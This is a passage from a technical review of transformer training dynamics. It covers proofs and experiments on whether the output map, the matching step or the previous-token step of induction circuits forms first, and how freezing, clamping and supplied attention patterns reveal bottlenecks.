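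Two later analyses make the argument precise for small starting weights. In one of them, Chen and Luo expand the output for weights of size $\varepsilon$. The leading term is a product of three weight matrices, so it has size $\varepsilon^3$. Queries and keys affect the output only by shifting attention away from uniform, which multiplies that term by $\varepsilon^2$. Their influence on the loss is therefore of order $\varepsilon^5$, and they barely change while the other matrices grow.

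Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, studied a one-layer transformer without a value matrix, trained on sequences in which each token either repeats the previous one, with probability $\lambda$, or comes from a fixed distribution. The embedding and output matrices grow first, in a time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The wait is logarithmic because only two small matrices multiply here, as in the middle row of the second table above. Training then approaches a saddle, a point where every gradient vanishes but some directions still lead downhill. From there, queries and keys grow exponentially:

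$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt} = c\,M W_K, \qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt} = c\,M W_Q,$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix that picks out one direction. The rate $c$ is proportional to $\lambda$ and to the fourth power of the size that the embedding and output matrices have reached. If no token depended on the one before it, $\lambda$ would be zero and attention would have no reason to grow. And since the two equations mirror each other, the analysis puts queries and keys after the other weights but puts neither of them ahead of the other.

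*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) suggests that this pattern is general when the starting weights are small. It conjectures that training moves from one saddle to the next, and that each plateau in the loss corresponds to one of these saddles.

### A fixed rule before an induction head

Differences in how many small parameters multiply can also order whole circuits. An n-gram rule predicts the next token from the last $n-1$ tokens and ignores everything earlier. Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, gave a simplified two-layer transformer two targets at once. One was a 4-gram rule in its simplest form, which repeats the token two places before the current one. The other was the output of an induction head. They prove that the model learns the fixed rule first. In an initial phase whose length does not grow with the length of the sequence,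 the error on the 4-gram target falls by at least 99%, while the error on the induction target falls by at most 1%. The induction error then stays on a plateau for a time proportional to

$$\frac{(1+\alpha^*)^2\, S\,\log(1/\sigma)}{w^{*2}},$$

where $S$ is the length of the sequence, $\sigma$ is the starting value of the parameters, $\alpha^*$ is the weight of the 4-gram target relative to the induction target, and $w^*$ sets how sharply the target induction head picks out matches.

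There are two causes, according to the proof. The head that learns the 4-gram rule attends by position, and a single parameter $p$ controls how quickly its attention falls off with distance. The gradient on $p$ doesn't contain $p$, so $p$ starts moving at full speed. The induction head attends by content, through a product of a query parameter and a key parameter. These two parameters start equal and stay equal, by the same conservation law as in the three-number model, and each can grow only in proportion to its current size. This proportional growth produces the factor $\log(1/\sigma)$.

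The other cause is that the induction target contributes much less to the initial loss than the other target does, by a factor of about $S$ when the two have equal weight. Saxe and colleagues found a similar effect in their linear networks, where the time to learn a relationship is inversely proportional to its strength. Judging by the formula, this cause can easily matter more than the first, since doubling the sequence length doubles the plateau, whereas cutting the starting values from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens it by only half.

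The theorem can't show the order in which components form within the induction circuit, because Wang and colleagues fixed that order by hand. They trained the first layer until it copied the previous token perfectly, froze it, and then trained the second layer. They also assigned each target its own head, which removes any competition between the two targets.

Their experiments relax some of these conditions. When they trained both layers of a standard two-layer transformer together on Wikipedia text, the positional parameters grew first. The queries and keys grew slowly at first, and the loss left its plateau when their growth sped up. In a separate test with 100-dimensional parameters, ordinary gradient descent learned the 4-gram rule but was still on the induction plateau when training ended. Adam learned the two targets in the same order, but it escaped the induction plateau after passing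 through several smaller ones.

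## Proofs that the output side forms first

A proof about the order of formation is most informative if all the components learn together. Bietti and colleagues had proved that three gradient steps can build the induction circuit from the output backwards, but each step trains a different matrix. Muşat and colleagues, who first posted their theorem in November 2025, train all the components together. In their simplified two-layer transformer, the output map forms first, then the matching step, then the previous-token step. Edelman and colleagues had reached the same order for the matching and previous-token steps in 2024, with a different model and task.

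In these models, the output map clearly forms first. It is less clear that the matching step forms before the previous-token step, because that order depends on how large a weight has to be before it counts as formed.

### From 19 numbers to three

Each training example in Muşat and colleagues' task lists $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one item. The model has to output that item's label. With three pairs, an example might be $a_1\,b_1\,a_2\,b_2\,a_3\,b_3\,a_3$, and the answer is $b_3$. The items and labels are new random vectors in every example, so memorizing pairs doesn't help. Each item also carries a random position vector, and its label carries the same vector with its halves swapped. The swap is the same in every example, so the first layer can learn to connect a label with the item before it.

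The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear layer. Each head uses a single matrix in place of separate query and key matrices, since only their product affects the attention scores. The heads have no value or output matrices, so they pass on whatever they attend to unchanged. Each attention layer concatenates its output with its input instead of adding them, which keeps the signals from interfering. With vectors of dimension $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 when $D = 32$.

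Very few of those weights can vary independently. Rotating all the items and labels together doesn't change the task, so it can't change the average gradient. A block of weights that compares items with items stays the same under every rotation only if it is a multiple of the identity matrix, and a block that compares items with positions only if it is zero. Weights that all start at zero already have this structure, and every gradient step preserves it. Muşat and colleagues use this argument to prove that 19 numbers describe the model throughout training: 3 for the first layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the linear layer. The proof assumes that each step uses the exact average gradient over all possible examples.

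During training, only three of the 19 numbers became large. These were the induction circuit's $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which represent the previous-token step in the first layer, the matching step in the second and the output map in the linear layer.

They then trained only these three numbers and kept the other 16 at zero. The curves looked very similar, and the circuit formed slightly earlier, so it can form without the other 16.

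### How the three numbers grow

To calculate formation times, Muşat and colleagues make several further assumptions. Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ learn, and they follow gradient flow from zero. All the vectors are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The repeated item is always the last one in the list, and no position can attend to itself. The last label then gives its own item a share $f$ of its attention, and the repeated item gives the correct label a share $a$:

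$$f = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + 2N - 2}, \qquad a = \frac{e^{\beta f}}{e^{\beta f} + 2N - 1}.$$

Their loss can be rearranged as

$$L = (1 - \gamma a)^2 + \frac{\gamma^2 (1-a)^2}{2N-1}.$$

The first term is the shortfall on the correct label, and the second is the cost of the other $2N-1$ vectors that the head mixes in. As long as attention is close to uniform, the three numbers approximately follow

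$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{\gamma\, e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \frac{\beta\gamma\, e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}.$$

**The output map.** As in the four-token toy model, the average that an untrained head returns already includes the right answer, here with weight $1/(2N)$. $\gamma$ therefore starts growing at a rate of $1/N$ and reaches ½ after about $0.69N$ units of time. For 32 pairs, the best use of uniform attention lowers the loss only from 1 to 0.984, so the loss looks almost flat while the output map forms.

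**The matching step.** The gradient on $\beta$ contains $\gamma$, so $\beta$ cannot grow until the output map has formed. Its growth also depends on a signal that distinguishes the correct label from the other positions, which comes from the trace left by the untrained first layer. The last label attends evenly to the $2N-1$ positions before it, one of which holds its own item, so the trace has weight $1/(2N-1)$. This weight and the small share of attention on the correct label each contribute a factor of $1/N$ to the gradient on $\beta$.

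For the previous-token step, the gradient on $\alpha$ contains both $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so strengthening the trace lowers the loss only to the extent that the second layer already responds to it.

$\beta$ grows before $\alpha$ because of the leak. With the leak, $\beta$ can grow while $\alpha$ is zero, but $\alpha$ can't grow until $\beta$ is nonzero. The toy model had no leak, so neither number had an advantage.

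With formation dated at ½, the theorem gives the order $T_\gamma < T_\beta < T_\alpha$, with

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2),$$

where $\Theta(N^2)$ means that the time stays between two fixed multiples of $N^2$ once $N$ is large enough. The proof bounds the speeds stage by stage. By the time $\gamma$ reaches ½, the other two have moved by at most an amount of order $1/N$. From then on, $\gamma$ stays between ½ and 3/2, and $\beta$ rises at a speed of order $1/N^2$. The speed of $\alpha$ is always less than $\beta$ times the speed of $\beta$, so $\alpha$ can't catch up while $\beta$ is below 1. In the last stage, $\alpha$ reaches ½ within about $4N^2$ further units of time.

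These are orders of growth, not exact times. Doubling the number of pairs from 32 to 64 should roughly double the formation time of $\gamma$ and quadruple the other two, but the theorem doesn't fix the constants. Solving the equations approximately gives an idea of them:

| Time to reach ½ | $N = 32$ | $N = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ (output map) | 22 | 44 |
| $\beta$ (matching) | about 1,000 | about 4,000 |
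| $\alpha$ (previous token) | about 1,800 | about 7,000 |

Muşat and colleagues trained the three-number model on lists of different lengths, and the measured times grew as predicted. Context length also matters in language models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that a simple equation combining batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form.

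### A higher threshold reverses part of the order

Muşat and colleagues write that once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have emerged, a very strong gradient "quickly drives the emergence of" $\alpha$. The proof doesn't establish this, because its last stage gives only an upper limit of order $N^2$ on the time taken. In the approximate solution, $\alpha$ reaches ½ about $0.75N^2$ units of time after $\beta$ does, nearly as long as $\beta$ took.

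The equations for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have most of their factors in common. Dividing one by the other and integrating gives a relation that holds exactly throughout training:

$$\alpha + \frac{e^{\alpha} - 1}{2N - 2} = \frac{\beta^2}{2}.$$

For long lists, $\alpha$ is therefore close to $\beta^2/2$ until $\alpha$ becomes large. When $\beta$ is ½, $\alpha$ is about ⅛, and it reaches ½ when $\beta$ is about 1. But $\alpha$ overtakes $\beta$ when both are a little above 2. With 32 pairs, changing the threshold from ½ to 3 would put $\alpha$'s formation before $\beta$'s. The usual compromise, a threshold at half of the final value, doesn't work here because the loss approaches zero only as the attention scores grow without limit.

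The relation also explains why Muşat and colleagues lowered the threshold for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1 in their plot of formation times when they wanted to separate the two curves more clearly. At that threshold, $\alpha$ takes about four times as long as $\beta$, compared with about 1.8 times as long at ½.

Attention scores alone would also give the opposite order, with the previous-token head forming first, as in the earlier invented example that compared them with weight probes. With 32 pairs, the last label puts half of its attention on its own item when $\alpha$ is about 4.1. At that point $\beta$ is about 3.2, and the repeated item still puts only about 7% of its attention on the correct label.

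The circuit also cannot do its job when all three numbers have just passed ½, the point at which Muşat and colleagues say that in-context learning has emerged. With 32 pairs, the correct label then receives 1.6% of the attention, which to one decimal place is what it would get under uniform attention. According to the equations, the circuit for long lists starts working at about $2.5N^2$, at the end of a burst in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ accelerate each other. "Quickly" describes that burst fairly, and the quadratic dependence on context length also holds for the working circuit. But the order of $\beta$ and $\alpha$ is mainly the order in which they start to grow. The matching step starts first, but the previous-token step is ahead by the time the circuit works.

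### Matching before looking back in Markov chains

Edelman and colleagues generate each training sequence from a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Every sequence has its own random table of these probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the context. The unigram strategy is crude and predicts each token according to how often it has appeared so far. The bigram strategy is better because it counts only the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, a statistical version of what an induction head does.

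Their theory uses a minimal model with two trainable parts and no softmax. A vector $v$ represents the first layer, where $v_1$ is the weight on the current token, $v_2$ is the weight on the token one step back, and so on. A matrix $W$ represents the second layer and compares the current token with what the first layer wrote at each earlier position. The bigram strategy needs $v_2$ to dominate and $W$ to be close to the identity matrix, so that each token matches only itself. The output map is fixed, so the theory covers only the order in which the other two components form.

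All the entries of $v$ and $W$ start at the same constant. For chains with two kinds of token, Edelman and colleagues calculate that the first gradient step raises the diagonal entries of $W$ about four times as much as the others. This is the right direction. The same step raises $v_j$ roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{(t-j+1)(t-j+2)}{2},$$

where $t$ is the length of the sequence. With 100 tokens, $v_1$ rises most and $v_2$ rises about 2% less, so the step contains almost no information about the one position that matters.

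While all the entries of $W$ are equal, the second layer reacts to every token in the same way, so it makes no difference which token the first layer has copied. Increasing $v_1$ then only helps the model count tokens, which is the unigram strategy. $W$, however, gets a weak but usable signal even while the first layer's weights are equal. The first layer then leaves a blend of all the tokens so far at every position, and the signal comes from comparing the current token with that blend. This is the same kind of leak as in the item-label task.

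On the second step, the diagonal of $W$ makes some tokens count more than others, and the first layer receives its first useful gradient. For long sequences, the part of the update that comes from this diagonal has a relative size of about 0.125 for $v_2$ and 0.102 for $v_1$, after correcting a sign error in the published formula. $v_2$ therefore takes a small lead. Edelman and colleagues also prove that two steps can be enough to reach the bigram strategy. This is weaker evidence about ordinary training because the proof uses a different distribution of chains for the second step and specially chosen learning rates and weight decay.

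Edelman and colleagues report similar observations in full two-layer transformers, but add that the evidence for the second layer learning first is "not so clear" there. The transformers did match another prediction of the minimal model. The minimal model's second step strengthens attention to tokens one, three and five positions back, although only one position back is useful. The transformers' position weights showed the same alternating pattern shortly before the loss fell. This suggests that their first layer learns in a similar way to the minimal model's, but it doesn't show which layer learns first.

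The transformers adopted the unigram strategy early and then stayed on a long plateau. To find out whether this stage helped, Edelman and colleagues trained other transformers on chains in which both tokens are equally common in the long run, so counting tokens is useless. Those models learned much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. In the minimal model, the first step on such data no longer favours $v_1$.

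Partial credit therefore appears to delay the circuit here by pulling the first layer towards the current token, which later training has to undo. The comparison is imperfect because changing the chains also changes the bigram statistics the models have to learn. But it is a useful contrast to the previous examples, in which partial credit for one component sped up the others.

### Which assumptions the order depends on

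**Zero initialization** accounts for part of the result. When $\gamma$ is zero, neither $\beta$ nor $\alpha$ has any gradient, so the output map has to change first. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives a similar result for deeper transformers whose parameters all start at zero, where the first gradient step leaves the weights inside every layer at zero. Muşat and colleagues defend zero initialization as a reasonable approximation to small random starting weights.

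In the three-number model, if $\beta$ starts at zero, $\alpha$ would have to start above about 0.38 to reach ½ first. Edelman and colleagues start from a non-zero constant and still find that the matching step gets the first useful gradient. This may not hold for large or structured starting weights, which could give the first layer a useful signal immediately.

**Orthonormal inputs** probably affect the speed more than the order. Random vectors overlap a little, which adds noise to the trace that the first layer leaves, but the overlaps are positive as often as negative, so they should largely cancel in the average gradient. The experiments with all 19 numbers used ordinary Gaussian vectors, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were still the three that grew.

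**Placing the query on the last pair** makes the starting gradient on $\beta$ smaller. The first layer averages over fewer positions early in the list, so early labels carry a much stronger trace of their items. If every pair is equally likely to be the target, the starting gradient on $\beta$ is about 4.4 times as large for a list of 32 pairs. Increasing $\alpha$ also helps less for the first few labels, because much of their attention already goes to the right item. Relaxing this assumption should therefore make the matching step happen earlier and the previous-token step lag slightly further behind it. It could also change the exact dependence on $N$.

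Muşat and colleagues explain the signal for $\beta$ by saying that each item's own label retrieves it most strongly, but this is true only when self-attention is banned. If positions could attend to themselves, the repeated item would retrieve itself from both its own position and the earlier one, and would carry about twice as strong a trace as the correct label. $\beta$ would still receive a positive gradient at the start, because attention on the correct label would rise above the average. But some of the growth in attention would go to the wrong position until $\alpha$ had become larger.

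**Training only three numbers** seems harmless within this architecture, since the other 16 changed the curves so little. The architecture itself is a larger simplification. In a standard head, the output map depends on at least two trainable matrices, and each can grow only if the other is nonzero. If $\gamma$ were the product of two numbers that both start at 0.01, it would take about $4.6N$ units of time to reach ½ instead of $0.69N$. $\gamma$ would still grow first, because the gradient on $\beta$ is proportional to $\gamma$ and stays small until $\gamma$ has grown.

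**Merging the query and key matrices** doesn't create the order either. Separating them gives $\beta$ two factors, $\beta = qk$, and does the same to $\alpha$. If each pair of factors starts out equal and positive, the equations give

$$\alpha \approx \alpha_0\, e^{\beta - \beta_0}$$

for long lists, where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are the starting values. With all four factors starting at 0.1, $\beta$ has to reach about 3.9 before $\alpha$ reaches ½. Separate matrices therefore widen the gap, at least when they start small.

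The optimizer could matter more than any of these simplifications. The long gap between $\gamma$ and the others arises because a gradient of order $1/N^2$ moves a weight much more slowly than one of order $1/N$. Adam rescales gradients, which largely removes such differences. An idealized version that moved every weight by the same amount at each step would start $\beta$ one step after $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ one step after $\beta$, and all three would reach ½ almost together. Edelman and colleagues trained their minimal model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and their transformers with AdamW, a variant of Adam. This may be one reason the order was harder to see in the transformers.

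The item-label task also builds in the assumption that the previous-token step can lower the loss only by helping the second layer find the right label. In ordinary text, that step can lower the loss somewhat on its own. Adding even a modest independent reward for $\alpha$ to the equations would let $\alpha$ grow before $\beta$, because $\beta$'s gradient is only of order $1/N^2$.

### Extensions, and a first layer that doesn't have to wait

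Some of the same researchers have since extended the approach to a broader class of tasks, including multi-step lookups and in-context n-grams, in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026). They use the cross-entropy loss common in language models, and each layer adds its output to the residual stream in the usual way. The queries and keys are still merged, and the value maps are fixed. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, they prove that a set of 28 directions is closed under training, meaning that weights that start within it never leave.

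Four of those directions grew in the experiments. Three were $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The fourth, $\delta$, is in the output layer and maps the current token to a partner that the model has memorized, without using the context. It was almost fully formed before the other three had grown much. The first component to form was therefore still in the output layer, but it belonged to a competing solution.

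Once $\delta$ is in place, the induction circuit learns more slowly, because many examples already have the right answer. Musat and colleagues prove that the gradient on the circuit shrinks to a fraction

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v$$

of its former size, where $f_r$ is the share of tokens too rare to memorize and $f_v$ is the share of common tokens that appear with an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the fraction is 19%. It applies equally to $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so under gradient flow it should delay the whole circuit without favouring one component over another.

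Initialization has a larger effect when the circuit can form in several places. With three layers of one head each, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The starting values determined which one formed. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need large starting values for both its own matching weight and that of the circuit in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that the second large value helped by suppressing the circuit in layers 1 and 3. A proof for a model with only one possible circuit can't capture this interaction.

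Another proof about Markov chains offers a possible counterexample. In *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), the first layer's position weights start at zero, and their first gradient already points most strongly to the immediately preceding token. Edelman and colleagues found almost no such preference at that stage. The proof trains the model in stages, beginning with the first layer, so it doesn't show which layer would form first if both learned together, but it does show that the first layer can sometimes learn before the second. In Edelman and colleagues' model it can't, because the second layer initially treats all tokens alike. If the later layers responded even slightly differently to different tokens from the start, the first layer could receive a useful gradient on the first step.

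## Experiments that freeze or supply components

The proofs assume simplified networks or special starting weights, but experiments can test the same dependencies between components by interfering with one component while the others train. Bietti and colleagues froze components at their untrained values, and Singh and colleagues supplied finished ones from the start of training. Both approaches show which components hold the others back. Neither directly shows the order in which components form in an undisturbed run, and a result about duplicate heads shows that inferring the order from these experiments can be misleading.

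### Weight matrices as memories

Bietti and colleagues generated sequences that followed the character statistics of a small Shakespeare dataset, except after a few trigger characters. Each trigger had a fixed successor within a sequence, which a model had to read from the context. When predicting successors that had already appeared, a two-layer transformer reached over 99% accuracy if the triggers were always the same characters and 95% if they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

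For the freezing experiments, they simplified the model so that each trained matrix had one job. They fixed the embeddings at random values and trained the key matrices of both layers, $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$, and the second layer's output matrix, $W_O^2$. They read each matrix as an *associative memory*, a store of paired vectors:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top.$$

If the vectors are nearly orthogonal, as random vectors in 128 dimensions are, then $v_j^\top W u_i \approx \alpha_{ij}$, so multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ retrieves its partner. For the induction circuit, $W_K^1$ has to pair each position with the one before it, $W_K^2$ each trigger with the mark "preceded by that trigger", and $W_O^2$ each attended character with the prediction of that character.

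Their recall probe compares a trained matrix $\hat W$ with the target pairs $\mathcal{M}$:

$$R = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{M}} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_{j'} v_{j'}^\top \hat W u_i = j\}.$$

This share does not measure how large the winning scores are, so a key matrix can have perfect recall while its scores are still too small to focus attention.

### Freezing layers until step 300

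To study the induction circuit alone, Bietti and colleagues removed the feed-forward layer and computed the loss only on successors the model could find in the context. They then froze some of the three matrices until step 300 and trained the others.

With the output matrix frozen, the key matrices learned nothing. With both key matrices frozen, the output matrix still learned the correct pairs, although accuracy stayed poor because the model averaged over the whole sequence. This is good evidence that, in this setting, the output matrix has to learn the pairs before the key matrices can learn.

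Attention learned nothing because the frozen output matrix had random values. In 128 dimensions, a random matrix typically gives a character's own prediction a score with a magnitude of about 0.09, equally likely to be positive or negative. Attending to the right character would then help with some characters and hurt with others, so the gradient doesn't push the key matrices in a consistent direction.

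The results for the two key matrices were less clear. $W_K^2$ was easier to learn with $W_K^1$ frozen than $W_K^1$ was with $W_K^2$ frozen, which suggests that the matching step can start before the previous-token step. This fits the theory, in which an untrained first layer passes on a weak trace of earlier tokens. But training both matrices together seemed to work better than training them in turn, possibly because each one improves the other's signal.

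The design also removed most of the reasons for a previous-token head to form early because, as in the item-label task, the first layer could lower the loss only through the second layer. The result therefore shows that the induction task itself gives the first layer little training signal at the start, but it doesn't show that the first layer of a language model must learn late.

$W_K^1$ also learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that a previous-token head only needs to mark the first appearance of each trigger, which usually comes early in a sequence. Even within one matrix, the measured formation date therefore depends on which positions are probed.

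They also trained a fuller model with nothing frozen. It had learned embeddings, a nonlinear feed-forward layer and layer normalization, which rescales the vectors between layers. The probe results were similar to those from the simplified model, so the main pattern doesn't seem to depend on random, fixed embeddings.

### A circuit in three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues support the freezing experiments with a theorem that three gradient steps, one on each matrix, can build the circuit. The proof assumes one trigger per sequence, uniformly distributed characters, unlimited data and very high-dimensional embeddings. Each training sequence ends at the trigger's second appearance, so the correct prediction is the character that followed the first appearance.

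The first step trains $W_O^2$ from zero while attention is uniform. The successor always appears somewhere in the context, so this step gives each character's own prediction a score of about $\eta/(NT)$, where $N$ is the number of characters, $T$ is the sequence length and $\eta$ is the step size. The scores for wrong predictions are about $N$ times smaller.

The model learns $W_K^2$ next. Since the output map now favours whatever token the head attends to, attending to the successor lowers the loss, and the untrained first layer has left a trace of the trigger at the successor's position. The useful part of the update is of order $1/T$, and the proof limits the error to order $T/N$, so the useful part is guaranteed to outweigh the error only if $N$ is much larger than $T^2$. The experiments are far from meeting this condition, with a vocabulary of $N = 65$ characters and sequences of length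 $T = 256$, although Bietti and colleagues note that a finer analysis could tighten part of the bound.

After two steps, the predictions are still close to chance. The first layer averages over all positions so far, so every position after the trigger contains some information about the trigger, and the second layer attends to all of those positions.

The last step trains $W_K^1$ and solves this problem. It pushes position $t$ to attend to position $t-1$ with a strength proportional to

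$$\frac{1}{t}\, P(\text{the trigger first appears at position } t-1).$$

The factor $1/t$ may be another reason early positions learned faster in the experiments. Large enough steps on the key matrices then make attention sharp.

The proof fixes the training order, one matrix at a time from the output backward, so it shows only that this order is sufficient. The reverse order would fail from the same starting point because the gradient on each key matrix contains, as a factor, the matrix that follows it in the network, as in the four-token toy model.

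### Clamping parts of the circuit throughout training

Freezing can show that one component depends on another, but it doesn't measure how much of the total delay each component causes. Singh and colleagues measured this by clamping activations throughout training.

The task was to label a third image from two labelled ones. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorizing them was useless. The standard version had 50 handwritten characters, with one image of each, and five labels. The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers.

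Accuracy first settled at 50%, well above the 20% expected from guessing among five labels. The model had learned to favour the two labels in the context but not to choose between them, so some form of copying must already have been working. This doesn't clearly show that the second layer's output map formed first, because first-layer heads were also contributing directly to the prediction at this stage. After the plateau, accuracy rose to 99.99%, and the model also handled unseen characters and unseen pairs of labels.

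In Singh and colleagues' three-vector model, the loss has no plateau when one vector learns alone. They used this result to divide the circuit into components. If the loss still has a plateau after they supply some operations, at least two interacting components probably remain, and if it falls smoothly, probably only one does. They applied this test to the circuit around a single second-layer head.

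| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | First layer, matching, copying | Plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| Where one first-layer head attends | Almost everything | Much the same |
| Whole first-layer operation | Matching, copying | Plateau, then a fall over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer, matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
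| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

This divided the circuit into the first layer, matching and copying. Researchers had often assumed that copying was easy and concentrated on the other two, but in these experiments, supplying the copying component shortened the fall at least as much as supplying the first layer.

The exact figures are less reliable as a ranking because the clamps make the task easier in different ways. In an ordinary network, the first layer adds its output to a vector that already holds the token, and the second layer has to separate the two. The first-layer clamp supplies them separately. The copying clamp turns the head's attention scores for the two labels directly into predictions and rules out every other label. These simplifications may account for part of each speed-up.

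Three of the eight first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and the other five helped with copying. When Singh and colleagues removed those five from the trained model but preserved the second layer's attention patterns, accuracy dropped to 34%. Their role in copying probably explains why supplying the previous-token pattern to one first-layer head made little difference, while forcing it on all eight slowed learning severely. It also complicates the idea of an output side, because copying in this network starts in the first layer.

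A partly formed component can already help the others. Singh and colleagues supplied second-layer heads that split their attention between the right label and the wrong one. The loss fell smoothly when most of the attention went to the right label. It fell more slowly as the split became more even, and at an even split the usual plateau returned. A head that attended only to the wrong label also led to smooth learning, because the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. So the rest of the circuit depends on whether the head's signal distinguishes the two labels, and it can use that signal long before the head would pass a strict threshold.

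### The slowest component depends on the data

Adding characters or labels delayed the induction circuit, and Singh and colleagues used clamping to trace each delay to one component. More characters slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying a great deal and barely affected matching. The researchers suggest that matching must be more precise when there are more characters, and that copying must be more precise when there are more labels.

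Both changes delayed learning when only the first layer was supplied, so tracking the induction head as a whole would have hidden the difference. The main results held across five random initializations, although in ordinary training the model sometimes learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

Bietti and colleagues saw a similar division in their probes. The circuit formed more slowly when sequences had few triggers or when the triggers were always the same rare characters, apparently because the output matrix learned slowly. Varying the triggers also slowed it, but in that case the key matrices seemed responsible. They offer this as a hypothesis, since they compared curves and did not supply components.

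The two studies used different tasks and methods, so their agreement is fairly convincing. It also means that a finding about which component is slowest applies only to the dataset studied. With enough labels and few characters, copying could become the main bottleneck even in a network where it started forming first.

### Learning alone and learning together

In the three-number model, a component that learns quickly under clamping can still form late in an ordinary run. Suppose again that $c$ earns partial credit. All three numbers start at 0.1, and $a$ has three times the learning rate of the other two.

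| Time to reach 0.5 | $a$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| With the other two numbers fixed at 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With all three learning | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Clamping gives the order $a$, $c$, but an ordinary run gives $c$, $a$, because the clamped times leave out the delay before $a$ gets a usable gradient. Freezing $c$ at zero stops $a$ completely, which shows that the delay exists but not how long it lasts or whether another component would have formed in the meantime.

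Singh and colleagues trained a model that formed eight duplicate induction heads in its second layer. They then retrained it from the same initial weights, with only one of these heads active throughout each run. Each head could learn the task alone, but more slowly than the full set. The extra heads evidently sped up learning, even though they weren't necessary for the finished solution.

Of the eight heads, Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and also formed first in the full network. The two orders differed after that. Head 1 formed second in the full network but was only sixth fastest alone. Once Head 3 has formed, it changes the remaining error and therefore the gradient on every other head. Pairing Head 3 with each of the others made learning almost as fast as in the full network, but the order still didn't match the full network's.

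Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence that later heads specialize in correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. The other heads tended to do worse than usual on sequences that Head 3 got wrong, which suggests that these sequences were simply harder. But when the researchers supplied perfect attention, Head 3's rare copying errors fell mostly on two of the five labels, which Heads 1 and 5 hardly ever got wrong. The race between heads therefore predicts the winner reasonably well, but not the order of the others.

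Tests on checkpoints come closer to the natural order because they don't alter training. Singh and colleagues gave each checkpoint a perfect induction pattern, without retraining it, to see how well it could already copy. They also tested each checkpoint with only a perfect previous-token pattern. Copying appeared to be ready before matching, but the model could hardly have passed the second test first, because that test requires both copying and matching, while the first requires only copying.

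### Other circuits, and other bottlenecks

Output-first order may not extend to circuits that have to calculate their answer. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to take 16 numbers and output the first one, followed by the sum modulo 17 of each neighbouring pair. The model quickly learned to copy the first number, but its accuracy on the sums stayed poor during a plateau in the loss.

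They then retrained the model with parts from a trained one. Supplying the embeddings and the query and key weights, which together determine where the model attends, removed the plateau. Supplying the feed-forward layer, which comes later in the network, left the plateau largely unchanged. Output-first order would suggest the reverse, but the result makes sense for this task because the feed-forward layer has no clear sum to learn until attention isolates two numbers.

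The failure of the supplied feed-forward layer is weaker evidence than the success of the supplied attention, because fixed weights can use a format that doesn't match the rest of the network. Singh and colleagues clamped activations to avoid this problem. The attention test mostly avoided it by keeping the embeddings that matched the supplied attention.

Scaling the model's attention gives better-controlled evidence that where it attends affects the length of the plateau. The model learned faster when Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start, and the plateau lasted longer when they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5.

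Attention is also the bottleneck in a circuit for recalling facts. In the standard account, early attention gathers the parts of a name, feed-forward layers use the name to look up stored facts, and late attention extracts the fact the sentence requires. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained an eight-layer model on invented biographies, each giving details such as a person's birthplace and employer. The model first learned which answers were common overall, then plateaued before learning facts about individuals.

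Zucchet and colleagues saved attention patterns from a reference model at different stages of its training and used them to replace a new model's patterns throughout its training. When the patterns came from after the reference model's plateau, the new model had no plateau. Their explanation is that until late attention focuses on the name, error signals spread over irrelevant words and the feed-forward layers learn slowly. This is an output-first argument, since late attention reads what the feed-forward layers write. The experiment only partly supports it, because it supplied attention in every layer at once.

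Learning was slower with attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 than with untrained patterns. At that stage, the reference model attended more to words that indicate the type of fact, such as a birthplace, than to the person's name. That helps with guessing a common answer but not with learning about a particular person. As in the Markov-chain task, the way attention was used early in training interfered with its later use.

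During ordinary training, both ends of this circuit seem to form before the middle is filled in, so the order is neither input-first nor output-first. The attention that gathers names appeared within a few hundred steps, possibly because it also helped the model predict which kind of sentence came next. Late attention to names grew during the plateau, and most learning of individual facts came afterwards.

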